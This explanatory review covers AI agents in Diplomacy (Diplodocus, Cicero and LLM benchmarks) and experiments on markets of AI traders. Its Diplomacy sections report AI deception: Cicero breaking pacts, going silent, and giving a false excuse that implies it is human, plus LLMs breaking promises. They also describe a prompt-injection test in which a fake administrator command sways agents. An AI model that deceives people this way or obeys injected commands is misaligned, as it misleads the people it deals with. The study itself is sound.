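In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined this kind of search with DORA's self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. The human model stayed fixed throughout training, so the agent's conventions couldn't drift far from human ones.

Instead of using a single λ for everyone, Diplodocus draws a value for each player in every iteration of the search, so simulated players depart from typical human play to different degrees. The values it uses in play range from 0.0001 to 0.1, and a player with a lower value puts more weight on its own score and less on playing like a typical human. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own action with λ at 0.0001, so it pursues its own score almost freely while modelling the other players as fairly human.

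The researchers entered two versions, trained with different λ values, in a 200-game tournament without messages, along with DORA and a newly trained BRBot. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people, with five minutes per turn. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included one AI agent but not which player it was. The organizers paid them by the hour instead of by results, to discourage collusion.

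| Agent | Average score (%) | Standard error (points) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27 | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13 | 3 | 32 |

The ranks are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country played. They include everyone who played at least five games. The person in second place had an average score of 25% over 13 games, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. A contractor also disrupted the tournament somewhat by ending many of the first 80 or so games too early.

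DORA could easily beat top players in the two-player game but was no better than average in a game with six people, which shows that self-play alone wasn't enough. The evidence that Diplodocus plays better than BRBot against people is weaker, because its four-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the difference, which is nearly six points. Diplodocus did have a clear advantage when the researchers drew opponents from a varied group of programs. Its two versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point.

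Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three judged a Diplodocus agent the strongest, and all chose one as the ally they would most like to have.

### Cicero and conversation

The agents described so far played without messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta built Cicero, which played the full game, including messages (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Cicero combined human-regularised planning with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from human games.

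Negotiation helps Cicero forecast moves. Its human model bases its predictions on the conversation as well as the board position, so each message can change the anchor policy. In one example, Cicero was playing France and had proposed a truce with England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and withdrew its own fleet. When England refused, it put the chance of an attack at about 90% and prepared to defend. When England agreed on condition that France leave two provinces open, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because the planner rated the full proposal as too dangerous.

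Cicero also has to account for other players who may coordinate in private messages it can't see. It first forecasts each opponent's actions separately, using the board and its own conversation with that player. It then draws 1,000 combinations of the opponents' actions and gives more weight to those that seem more likely if the players coordinate than if they act independently. Finally, it picks a good response to the weighted combinations, with a small penalty for differing from what a person would do after the same conversations.

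The plan also controls what Cicero writes. Before each message, the planner selects the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it will try to get the recipient to give. The language model then writes a message consistent with both. Filters then remove many messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Nobody told its 82 human opponents that they were playing an AI agent. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who had played at least five games. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognized it as an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

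Cicero played strongly against real people, but this doesn't show how much its conversation contributed, because it also had an excellent planner. It chose messages only for their effect on the current turn's orders and didn't model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Tactics or persuasion?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They organized 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, clearly more than the 14 or so it would have won if every seat had had an equal chance.

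Before each negotiation, the researchers recorded the orders that every player intended to give. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient then gave a suggested order that it hadn't planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. Software identified the suggestions in the messages and made some mistakes. The participants also knew that AI agents were playing and became fairly good at spotting them, so they may have rejected some of Cicero's suggestions because they came from an AI.

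In a separate experiment, the researchers had seven copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. Depending on the game, the three could converse normally, could send only messages about game actions, or sent random messages from old human games. The best arrangement gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

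So Cicero hardly needed meaningful conversation to do well against copies of itself, but the copies shared conventions, which left them less to settle by talking. Among people, a player who sent only random messages would presumably attract suspicion and lose allies. Together, the two experiments suggest that planning accounted for most of Cicero's strength, but they don't show how it would have done against people without talking to them.

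### How honest was Cicero?

Cicero's designers describe its dialogue as largely honest and helpful. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behavior by AI systems, disputes this. In one of its examples, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. In another, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it gave a false excuse implying it was a person with a girlfriend.

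The broken agreement is consistent with Cicero's design. Each of its messages is supposed to reflect its plan at the time, but Cicero recalculates the plan after every message it sends or receives. It can therefore make a promise that matches its plan and then change the plan before orders are due, and nothing requires it to keep the promise.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke its word less often than people did. Their software detected broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. About half of the detections in a test sample were false alarms, so these rates are rough. Yet people marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also reported lying more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to one another.

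*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, that may partly explain the distrust. He recalls that Cicero often stopped writing to a player when it planned something that player would dislike. The language model could produce only messages that fitted the plan, and the filters rejected all of them because they would have revealed the plan. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologize for not having seen the player's message in time. People often accepted the excuse, at least the first time. A count of broken promises would not include this behavior, because Cicero had promised nothing.

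Diplodocus could mislead people without sending any messages. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war, but then repeatedly supported Austrian units that didn't need help. When Zijlstra took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus attacked.

Zijlstra also remembers strategies that experienced players would avoid. As Germany, Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and left its western border weak. A French attack would have hurt it badly, but most French players didn't attack because they saw a naval Germany as no threat. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured territory there and finished in a very strong position. These are one insider's memories of striking games, so they are weak evidence of how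 often such strategies worked. Zijlstra has since adopted a milder version of the approach, but he still avoids the full German opening. He suspects it would raise his average score, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

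## How do general-purpose language models play Diplomacy?

Diplodocus and Cicero can play only Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play it too, including the negotiation, from a written description of the board. In the most recent attempt to improve one, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by reinforcement learning. The model played short, ten-phase games in groups of 16, and training reinforced its actions in games that scored above their group's average. It gained a point for each supply centre it took, lost a point for each centre it lost, and earned a small bonus for each message it sent while planning moves. The reward didn't depend on whether it kept its promises.

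The researchers studied 6,400 games from two training runs. The model improved in one run but not in the other. They used other models to search the game records for habits, then checked whether knowing about a habit helped a judge model tell games played early in training from later ones. It helped the judge to know about the habit of asking questions to gather intelligence, but not about invalid support orders or offers of pacts to powers that the model was secretly planning to attack. So there is little evidence that training made the model better at giving support orders or more deceitful. But the judge saw only short excerpts, many of which may have contained no orders.

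### How a model sees the board

Yan and colleagues connected language models to the game using software, called a harness, from *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026). The harness lets general-purpose models play without Diplomacy training. It describes the map in text, territory by territory. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the Austrian fleet in Trieste, and the nearest supply centres that Italy doesn't hold, with a path to each. The model also receives earlier orders and their results, its own goals and diary, and its current rating of every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

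A turn begins with rounds of messages, three in the main tests. All the models write at the same time, so none of them can answer a proposal that arrives in the last round. Each model then summarizes the negotiations for itself, including which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. Finally, it writes its orders. The prompt includes a warning that the full conversation won't be available at this stage, so a model may forget any agreement it left out of the summary. If an order is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, and eventually makes the unit hold if the order is still invalid.

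The prompt makes alliances harder by leaving support for other powers' units out of its list of possible orders. The appendix by Duffy and colleagues shows that the list includes a unit's own moves and its support for the same player's other units. A model that has promised to support an ally must therefore work out the right order for itself.

### Scores for models from 2025

In the main benchmark, the tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended by 1925. The score is the sum of the years France survived, its supply centres at the end and, if it won, the years remaining. Surviving to 1925 appears to be worth 25 points on its own.

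OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2, Kimi K2 scored 40.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B scored between 38.1 and 39.5. These six scores have margins of error of about three points, so their order means little. Qwen3-235B scored 35.4, and the other five models scored between 29.4 and 32.8. The lowest score, by Gemma 3 12B, is what France, which starts with three centres, would get for surviving with four or five.

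Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3 did worse than it could have because it was reluctant to attack players it was friendly with. They reran the benchmark without messages, and o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 points when the models could talk. This fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, because the two leads differ by about 2.5 points and the reported p-values imply a standard error of nearly three points on that difference.

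### Orders that achieve nothing

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. If 10% of orders are invalid and errors are independent, an attack that needs one move and two supports will have all three orders accepted only 73% of the time. For most models, the number of invalid orders also grew with the number of units they commanded, though for o3 it barely increased.

A legal order can be useless too. If an army in Marseille supports a move from Paris to Burgundy, but the army in Paris goes to Picardy, the support has no effect. Duffy and colleagues found that about half of all orders to support a move succeeded. The rest typically failed because an enemy attacked the supporting unit, or because the order was legal but had no effect. The researchers don't report how often a useless support was meant for an ally's unit, which would be the most direct measure of failed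 coordination between players.

The most common way models wasted orders was by telling units to hold. Many models, especially small ones, did this more than half the time. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1% as the prompts became more aggressive. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the most aggressive prompt and three out of ten with the original. Some of the small models' weakness therefore came from the original prompt.

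Leaving past orders out of the prompt also helped, because models tended to be swayed by their earlier orders. Ni and colleagues found that including past orders didn't consistently help models predict other players. Adding a dozen worked examples of orders and an explanation of supports raised the success rate of moves but did little to improve that of supports.

### Lies or mistakes?

To measure how reliable the models were as allies, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, pick out the promises in their messages and compare them with the orders that followed. They did this for eight games per model. These are the percentages of promises that GPT-4o counted as broken:

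| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 18.9 | 34.1 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| To stay neutral | 10.4 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| To attack together | 59.8 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| To support a unit | 65.8 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would restrict them strategically, so they break the most restrictive ones. But incompetence would produce the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, which many models did most of the time anyway, but to keep a promise of support it must remember the promise, work out an order that isn't on its list, and write that order correctly.

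The method can also count innocent behavior as betrayal. Duffy and colleagues told GPT-4o, the judge, to look for failures to act and to consider whether the player was under severe pressure, but they didn't tell it to excuse honest mistakes. They also listed phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible commitments, so a proposal the other player rejected could count as a promise. When they ran the judge three times on 50 messages, its verdicts agreed only moderately.

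Suppose France promises to support a German move into Belgium, and the support never comes. France lied if it had no intention of helping when it made the promise. If it meant to help but named the wrong province, it made a planning error. If it was sincere but changed its mind after hearing from England, it broke its promise without having lied. The harness has each model record its intentions before it writes its orders, which helps tell these cases apart, but the prompt gave GPT-4o only the promises and the actions that followed. The overall rates of broken promises, from 35.2% for Gemini to 51.2% for Kimi K2, therefore don't measure how often the models lied.

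Some betrayals were clearly deliberate. In one game, Kimi K2 played France and threatened to invade Italy unless it pulled back two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded about a year and a half later. In its diary at the time, Kimi K2 described the army in Tuscany as well placed to threaten Italy. This shows that Kimi K2 planned the attack, but not that it was already planning it when it made the deal.

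In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models to deceive. A model played Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and had to improve its relations with them using a prescribed method. Copies of Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command inserted into a message succeeded 31% of the time. People negotiating with each other aren't vulnerable to such commands. An agent that reads messages from rivals has to evaluate the claims in them and never follow them as instructions.

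### More players, more reasoning

Another benchmark, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives models increasingly social tasks, from single-agent planning puzzles through chess and the cooperative card game Hanabi to Diplomacy. It first tests whether models have the basic skills for Diplomacy, and only some go on to the full game. It then assesses whether they get facts about the board right, how good their orders are and how they negotiate, for example whether others accept their proposals. A model that proposes an illegal move gets up to ten retries before it loses automatically. The retries keep games going, but a model that needs nine can end up with the same result as one that needs none.

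Across the benchmark, models were reasonably good at retrieving facts and planning a few steps ahead. They did worse when a plan had many dependent steps on a large board, or when they had to coordinate under uncertainty. Large-scale social interaction also seemed to make the reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, less coherent.

Larger groups didn't hurt every model, however. In Hanabi, o1's average score fell from 16.4 with two players to 14.2 with five, but the smaller o1-mini improved from 6.8 with two players to 11.4 with four. Hanabi players take turns, so these results may not apply to Diplomacy, where players submit secret orders simultaneously.

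### Choosing orders one unit at a time

DipLLM is a language model that Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned for Diplomacy without messages. Like DipNet, it chooses an order for one unit, then for the next, taking the earlier choices into account:

P(all orders) = P(order 1) × P(order 2, given order 1) × P(order 3, given orders 1 and 2) × …

Xu and colleagues train the model towards the policy that piKL finds, which balances expected score against similarity to human play. This policy gives a weight to every complete set of orders. The weight of a single unit's order is the total weight of all the complete sets that contain it, so the order chosen for the first unit already takes into account what the other units could do.

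Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseille, and the four possible sets of orders have these weights:

| | Marseille supports a move to Burgundy | Marseille holds |
|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy | 6 | 1 |
| Paris holds | 1 | 2 |

The weights total 10, so the program moves the Paris army with probability 7/10. If it does, it orders the support with probability 6/7, which makes the chance of a supported attack 6/10, as the weights require. The program attacks without support, or supports an attack that never happens, only 20% of the time. If it chose each order separately with the same overall probabilities, this would happen 42% of the time. Two allied players who each control one of the armies have to choose separately because neither can see the other's order, so choosing unit by unit doesn't help them coordinate.

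Xu and colleagues show that the unit-by-unit choices reproduce piKL's policy. Their proof that such policies approach a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't guarantee this for Diplomacy, which has seven players.

To collect training data for DipLLM, the researchers had DipNet play 500 games and used piKL to evaluate the possible orders. They estimate that this is 1.5% of the data Cicero needed, but they inferred Cicero's figure from the number of processors its developers used. The comparison also understates the data DipLLM depends on, because DipNet had learned from a large collection of human games and the piKL evaluations relied on a value network already trained with reinforcement learning.

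Even so, DipLLM outscored Cicero, DORA and DipNet in games among a mixed group of programs. Its average score was 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, 5.7% for DORA and 1.8% for DipNet. All the programs played without search, so Cicero had neither its planner nor its conversation. In a further test against six copies of Cicero with search restored, DipLLM still won more than one seventh of its games.

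The language model played best when it was fine-tuned and chose its orders one by one, scoring 29.4% against six DipNets. Without fine-tuning, it scored 9.9% when it chose its orders one by one and 0.2% when it chose them all at once. With fine-tuning, it still scored only 0.8% when it chose them all at once.

### Games among models and games with people

Much of the public impression of how chatbots play comes from *AI Diplomacy*, a set of games that the media company Every began streaming in June 2025. Eighteen models took part, seven at a time, and each could send up to five messages per phase before submitting secret orders. Every reported that o3 schemed and manipulated its rivals, that Claude often preferred peace to victory, and that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". The contest pitted existing models against one another, so "learned" is misleading if it suggests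 training. The models' aggression may also have come from their instructions, since the standard prompt in the harness that Duffy and colleagues published gives each model the goal of world domination and advises it to expand aggressively.

According to Every's *would your llm ever lie to you* (2025), Every ran dozens of games, which is few for ranking 18 models. If there were 36 games and the models shared the seats equally, each model would have played 14 times. If every game had a winner and all the models were equally good, each would win two games on average, but about two of the 18 would win four or more by luck and look twice as good as the rest.

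More games would reduce the luck, but they wouldn't show how the models play with people. DORA dominated games full of its own copies but not games with people. A language model's results may depend just as much on who else is playing. Kimi K2 bullied Devstral-Small's Italy in one game, but in another, as Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire and was soon eliminated. These are single games, so they don't show how common such differences are. Human opponents may also distrust a player they recognize as an AI, as they did with Cicero.

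Duffy and colleagues used no human players, and Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs. The full-game scores above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would play. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently tested newer models in Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team tries to avoid detection. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes them carrying out brilliant secret schemes together but still showing weaknesses in long-term strategy. Newer models may therefore be better conspirators in Diplomacy too. But a Clocktower team mainly needs to keep its story consistent, whereas Diplomacy allies also have to write secret orders that match exactly.

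## Do markets made up of AI traders find the right price?

Developers usually tune a trading agent with a backtest, which runs the agent over recorded prices and adds up what it would have earned. This turns a market of competing actors into a single-actor problem, because the recorded prices stay the same however much the agent buys, and no rival copies its strategy or trades against it. An agent can therefore do well in a backtest without predicting how anyone will respond to it.

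### Profits that disappear when the agent trades

Suppose a share costs $100 today and an agent has correctly learned that it will cost $101 tomorrow. In a backtest, buying 10,000 shares today and selling them tomorrow earns $10,000. In a real market, the agent's orders move the price, say up ten cents for every 1,000 shares it buys and down ten cents for every 1,000 it sells. Buying 10,000 shares then raises the price from $100 to $101, so the agent pays $100.50 a share on average. Selling them the next day lowers the price from $101 to $100, so it also receives $100.50 a share on average and earns nothing.

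With q thousand shares, the profit in thousands of dollars is

q × (1 − 0.1q).

The agent's profit peaks at $2,500, when it trades 5,000 shares. In a backtest, buying as many shares as possible would look most profitable. If a rival has learned the same pattern and also trades 5,000 shares, their combined orders move the price as far as one order of 10,000 would, and neither makes a profit.

More detailed tests replay every recorded order, but the traders behind those orders still don't react. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), no recorded trader changes a price or withdraws an offer in response to the agents. This matters more when the tested algorithm's orders are larger. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) treats it as a mild simplification when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading,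 but a strained one at 6.9%.

Paper trading, in which an agent trades pretend money at live prices, has the same gap. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), an agent traded this way for 102 days with real timing, but its orders had no effect on the market. Many studies leave out even transaction costs, which are simpler to include. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Agentic Trading*, only 47 came with explicit ones.

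### Backtests compared with real money

The best recent comparison tested the same methods over the same dates in all three ways. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, began with 32 methods for trading ten large cryptocurrencies. They moved the more successful ones on to paper trading and then gave four of them real money. These are the four methods' returns from 24 August to 21 September 2026, in percent:

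| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, a language model | 6.2 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| LSTM, a neural network | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| XGBoost, a decision-tree method | −3.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| TRA, a neural network | −9.2 | −10.8 | −14.7 |

Holding Bitcoin would have earned 11.6%. The average return was −2.2% in the backtests and −3.0% with real money, but two of the four methods did better with real money, so the backtests weren't consistently too optimistic. Real orders went through at prices about six times further from the intended ones than in paper trading, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the agents' own orders from other causes. The sample is also very small, with only four methods tested over four weeks.

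Returns changed a lot from one period to another. The eight machine-learning methods that Yu and colleagues chose for paper trading had a median return of 36.0% in a backtest on 2025 prices, but −9.8% in paper trading in the summer of 2026. Six of the eight also lost money in backtests on the summer's prices. So the main problem was probably that the patterns from 2025 didn't last, or that the chosen methods had been lucky.

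Backtests can also mislead for other reasons. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 rule-based strategies that financial institutions had sold to investors. Their returns, adjusted for volatility, fell by two to three percentage points after launch, mostly because conditions before launch had been unusually good. Language models may also have memorized what happened during the period on which developers test them. *Profit Mirage* (2025) compared two periods in which the market rose by about 13%, one before the model's training data ended and one after. All five LLM-based methods did much worse in the later period.

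Such agents can also fail to make money for reasons other than price impact. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of LLM agents that traded mostly with simulated money. The software filled their simulated orders at the current price regardless of size, yet the fleet lost $148,000 before fees in seven weeks.

### Vernon Smith's auction with language models

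A trader can lose money in a market that works well, so these losses don't show whether a market of AI traders would find the right price. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith devised a classic test of this, the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with language models.

Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium price was $2.00, because six buyers were willing to buy and six sellers were willing to sell at that price. No trader could calculate it, because each knew only its own limit. Smith's experiments are famous because people found the equilibrium price anyway, by trading for a few rounds.

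Struski and colleagues ran each market ten times, with five rounds per run. Price dispersion measures how far prices typically are from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the most they could have gained.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | not given |
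| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 0.72 |

By the fifth round, people's prices were typically about seven cents from the equilibrium, while Gemini's were 56 cents away. Only the small GPT model showed a clear trend towards the equilibrium.

Efficiency depends on who trades, not on the price. If the buyer with a limit of $3.25 trades with the seller with a limit of $0.75, they together gain $2.50 whatever price they agree on. All the traders together can gain at most $7.50 in a round. If the $3.25 buyer misses out and a $1.75 buyer trades instead, the total gain falls by $1.50, or 20% of the maximum. Struski and colleagues conclude that the models' markets were less efficient than human ones, but they give no efficiency figure for people. Their comparison is therefore based on prices and the number of trades,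 and the human numbers seem to come from a single session.

### Haggling one cent at a time

Markets of GPT-5.4 agents were inefficient mainly because the agents made too few trades. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round, when six would have been efficient. A new offer had to improve on the best one, and most agents improved it by a single cent. GPT-5.4's agents also tended not to trade until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed. If the first bid is $1.00 and the first asking price is $3.00, closing the gap one cent at a time takes about 200 turns, and a round lasted at most 300.

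A higher limit on turns might have led to more trades, but traders in a slow market still miss opportunities while it settles. Gemini's agents accepted offers more readily, when the gap was about 50 cents. This probably helps explain why their prices varied so much, since the price then depended heavily on which side accepted the other's offer.

The small GPT model did best, partly because its buyers were more flexible. Nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, while over 90% of the sellers' were a single cent. This difference may also be why the model's average price stayed above $2.00 in every round. The researchers warn against concluding that smaller models generally make better traders, because they didn't design the experiment to test this.

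The software called on agents one at a time, in random order, and each could see the best current offers before making its own. Simultaneous moves therefore can't fully explain the failure. The agents had trouble deciding when to stop bargaining even when they could see every offer.

### Bubbles when everyone orders at once

In a call auction, traders submit their orders together, and shares trade at the single price that lets the most change hands. Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran call auctions with 14 language models in *Dissecting AI Trading*. In the basic version, 20 copies of one model each started with 100 units of cash and four shares. They traded for 20 rounds and could not borrow.

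Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earned 0.7 per round, a share was worth 14 throughout. The agents' instructions included this figure.

Averaged over all the models, prices still rose above 14 in the early rounds and then fell back. Results varied widely between models. Prices were typically about 10 units from the true value with GPT-4o mini and almost 11 with Llama 3.1 70B. Six models had typical errors below 0.6, including Llama 3.3 70B, the successor to Llama 3.1 70B.

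The agents tended to forecast that recent price rises would continue, and those who expected higher prices were more likely to buy. Instructions could change this behavior. The average price appears to have been 17.0 with the ordinary prompt, 22.3 when the researchers encouraged agents to follow trends, and 14.7 when they discouraged them from extrapolating.

Ouyang and Sui also ran markets with 12 copies each of two models. Mixing usually improved the worst models' markets and worsened the best models' markets. GPT-4o mini's typical error fell from about 10 to 7, while that of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.2 to 2.9.

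### Bubbles made of forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 experiment in which participants submit price forecasts instead of orders. Six agents forecast the next price at the same time, and the current price follows from their average:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05.

Here 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the true value. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast that is too high nearly comes true. Agents earned points for accurate forecasts over 50 periods. The researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

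Five of the 15 models formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies:

| Participants | Runs with a bubble (%) | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 83 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 100 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
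| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

The peak prices are averages over all runs, including those without a bubble. Most of the models' bubbles grew about twice as fast as people's and took longer to deflate. Of the ten models that formed no bubbles, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini stayed very close to it. The other seven were less accurate but didn't push prices high enough to count as a bubble. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only when a model is capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not to settle on the true value. In line with this, Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles when the team switched off its reasoning.

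Mixed markets were harder to predict. One market combined six models, of which only OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles on their own. It produced a bubble in 26 of 50 runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. The price rose well above 660, which is about the highest it could have gone if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had kept forecasting the true value of 60. They must have followed the other models instead.

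That was sensible for an agent that earned points for accuracy. When Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began forecasting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 mini in the same position. But bubbles in Gemini's market rose and fell faster than in a market of six Qwen3-14B agents, while those in GPT-5 mini's market rose and fell more slowly. Gemini may have had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes cited the price formula, which wasn't in its instructions. It may have learned the formula from publications about the original experiment.

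### Why the experiments disagree

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), an earlier call-auction experiment, found smaller bubbles among language models than among people. Saxena and colleagues, however, found that some models' bubbles were at least as large as people's. Prices in Ouyang and Sui's experiment rose above the true value, but it had no human group, so it doesn't show whether people would have pushed prices higher.

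The findings differ partly because the papers define a bubble differently. Ouyang and Sui count any price above the true value, while Saxena and colleagues require a price five times the true value. The definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because GPT-4o mini's typical error in the call auction was about 74% of the true value, while its price in the forecasting experiment peaked at only 58% above the true value on average.

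The tasks also differ. Traders in the call auction could spend only the cash they had, which limited how high prices could go, whereas forecasters risked no money and could predict any price up to 1,000. Forecasters who joined a bubble earned points if they were right about the next price, while traders who joined one had to sell before the end or accept 14 for a share that cost more.

The strongest models seem to do well in one experiment and badly in another. Gemini 3 Flash priced the asset perfectly when all the forecasters were copies of it, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most scattered prices in Smith's auction. These are different models, but the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A forecaster can calculate the true value of 60 by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 5%. In Smith's auction, the right price depends on 22 private limits, so traders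 can discover it only through one another's offers.

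## Can many similar trading agents destabilise a market?

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. A large automated program was selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. As volatility rose, fewer orders remained in the market, so each further sale moved the price more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites the crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion, as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in step. Those algorithms were far simpler than language models, but Ross and colleagues ask whether language models, which learn from much the same text, could act in step too.

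### Why adding agents may not help

Suppose many agents trade the same share and each makes some error in its orders. Independent errors mostly cancel out, but if the errors are correlated, part of the error remains however many agents join the market. Ross and colleagues call this remainder the risk floor.

The floor follows from the variance of an average. Let σ² be the variance of each agent's error, N the number of agents and ρ the average correlation between two agents' errors. The variance of the total error has N terms of σ², one per agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by N² gives

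variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. Attendance at El Farol swings for the same reason when people's choices are correlated.

Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives:

| Agents | Variance with correlated errors | Variance if errors were independent |
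|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Going from one agent to eight nearly halves the variance, but adding 92 more reduces it by only another 11%. In total, 100 agents reduce the variance about as much as two independent ones would.

### Do better models make more similar errors?

The estimates come from an experiment in which seven language models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers gave each model every scenario five times and averaged its orders for each one. They then fitted a straight line relating each model's orders to the price gap, and treated whatever the line didn't explain as the model's error.

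Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the errors of two capable models tended to be more strongly correlated than those of two weak ones. This was true whether the researchers measured capability by a general knowledge and reasoning test or by people's votes in a chatbot arena. Whether the two models came from the same company made no clear difference. If that is right, a market can't get below the floor just by using models from several companies.

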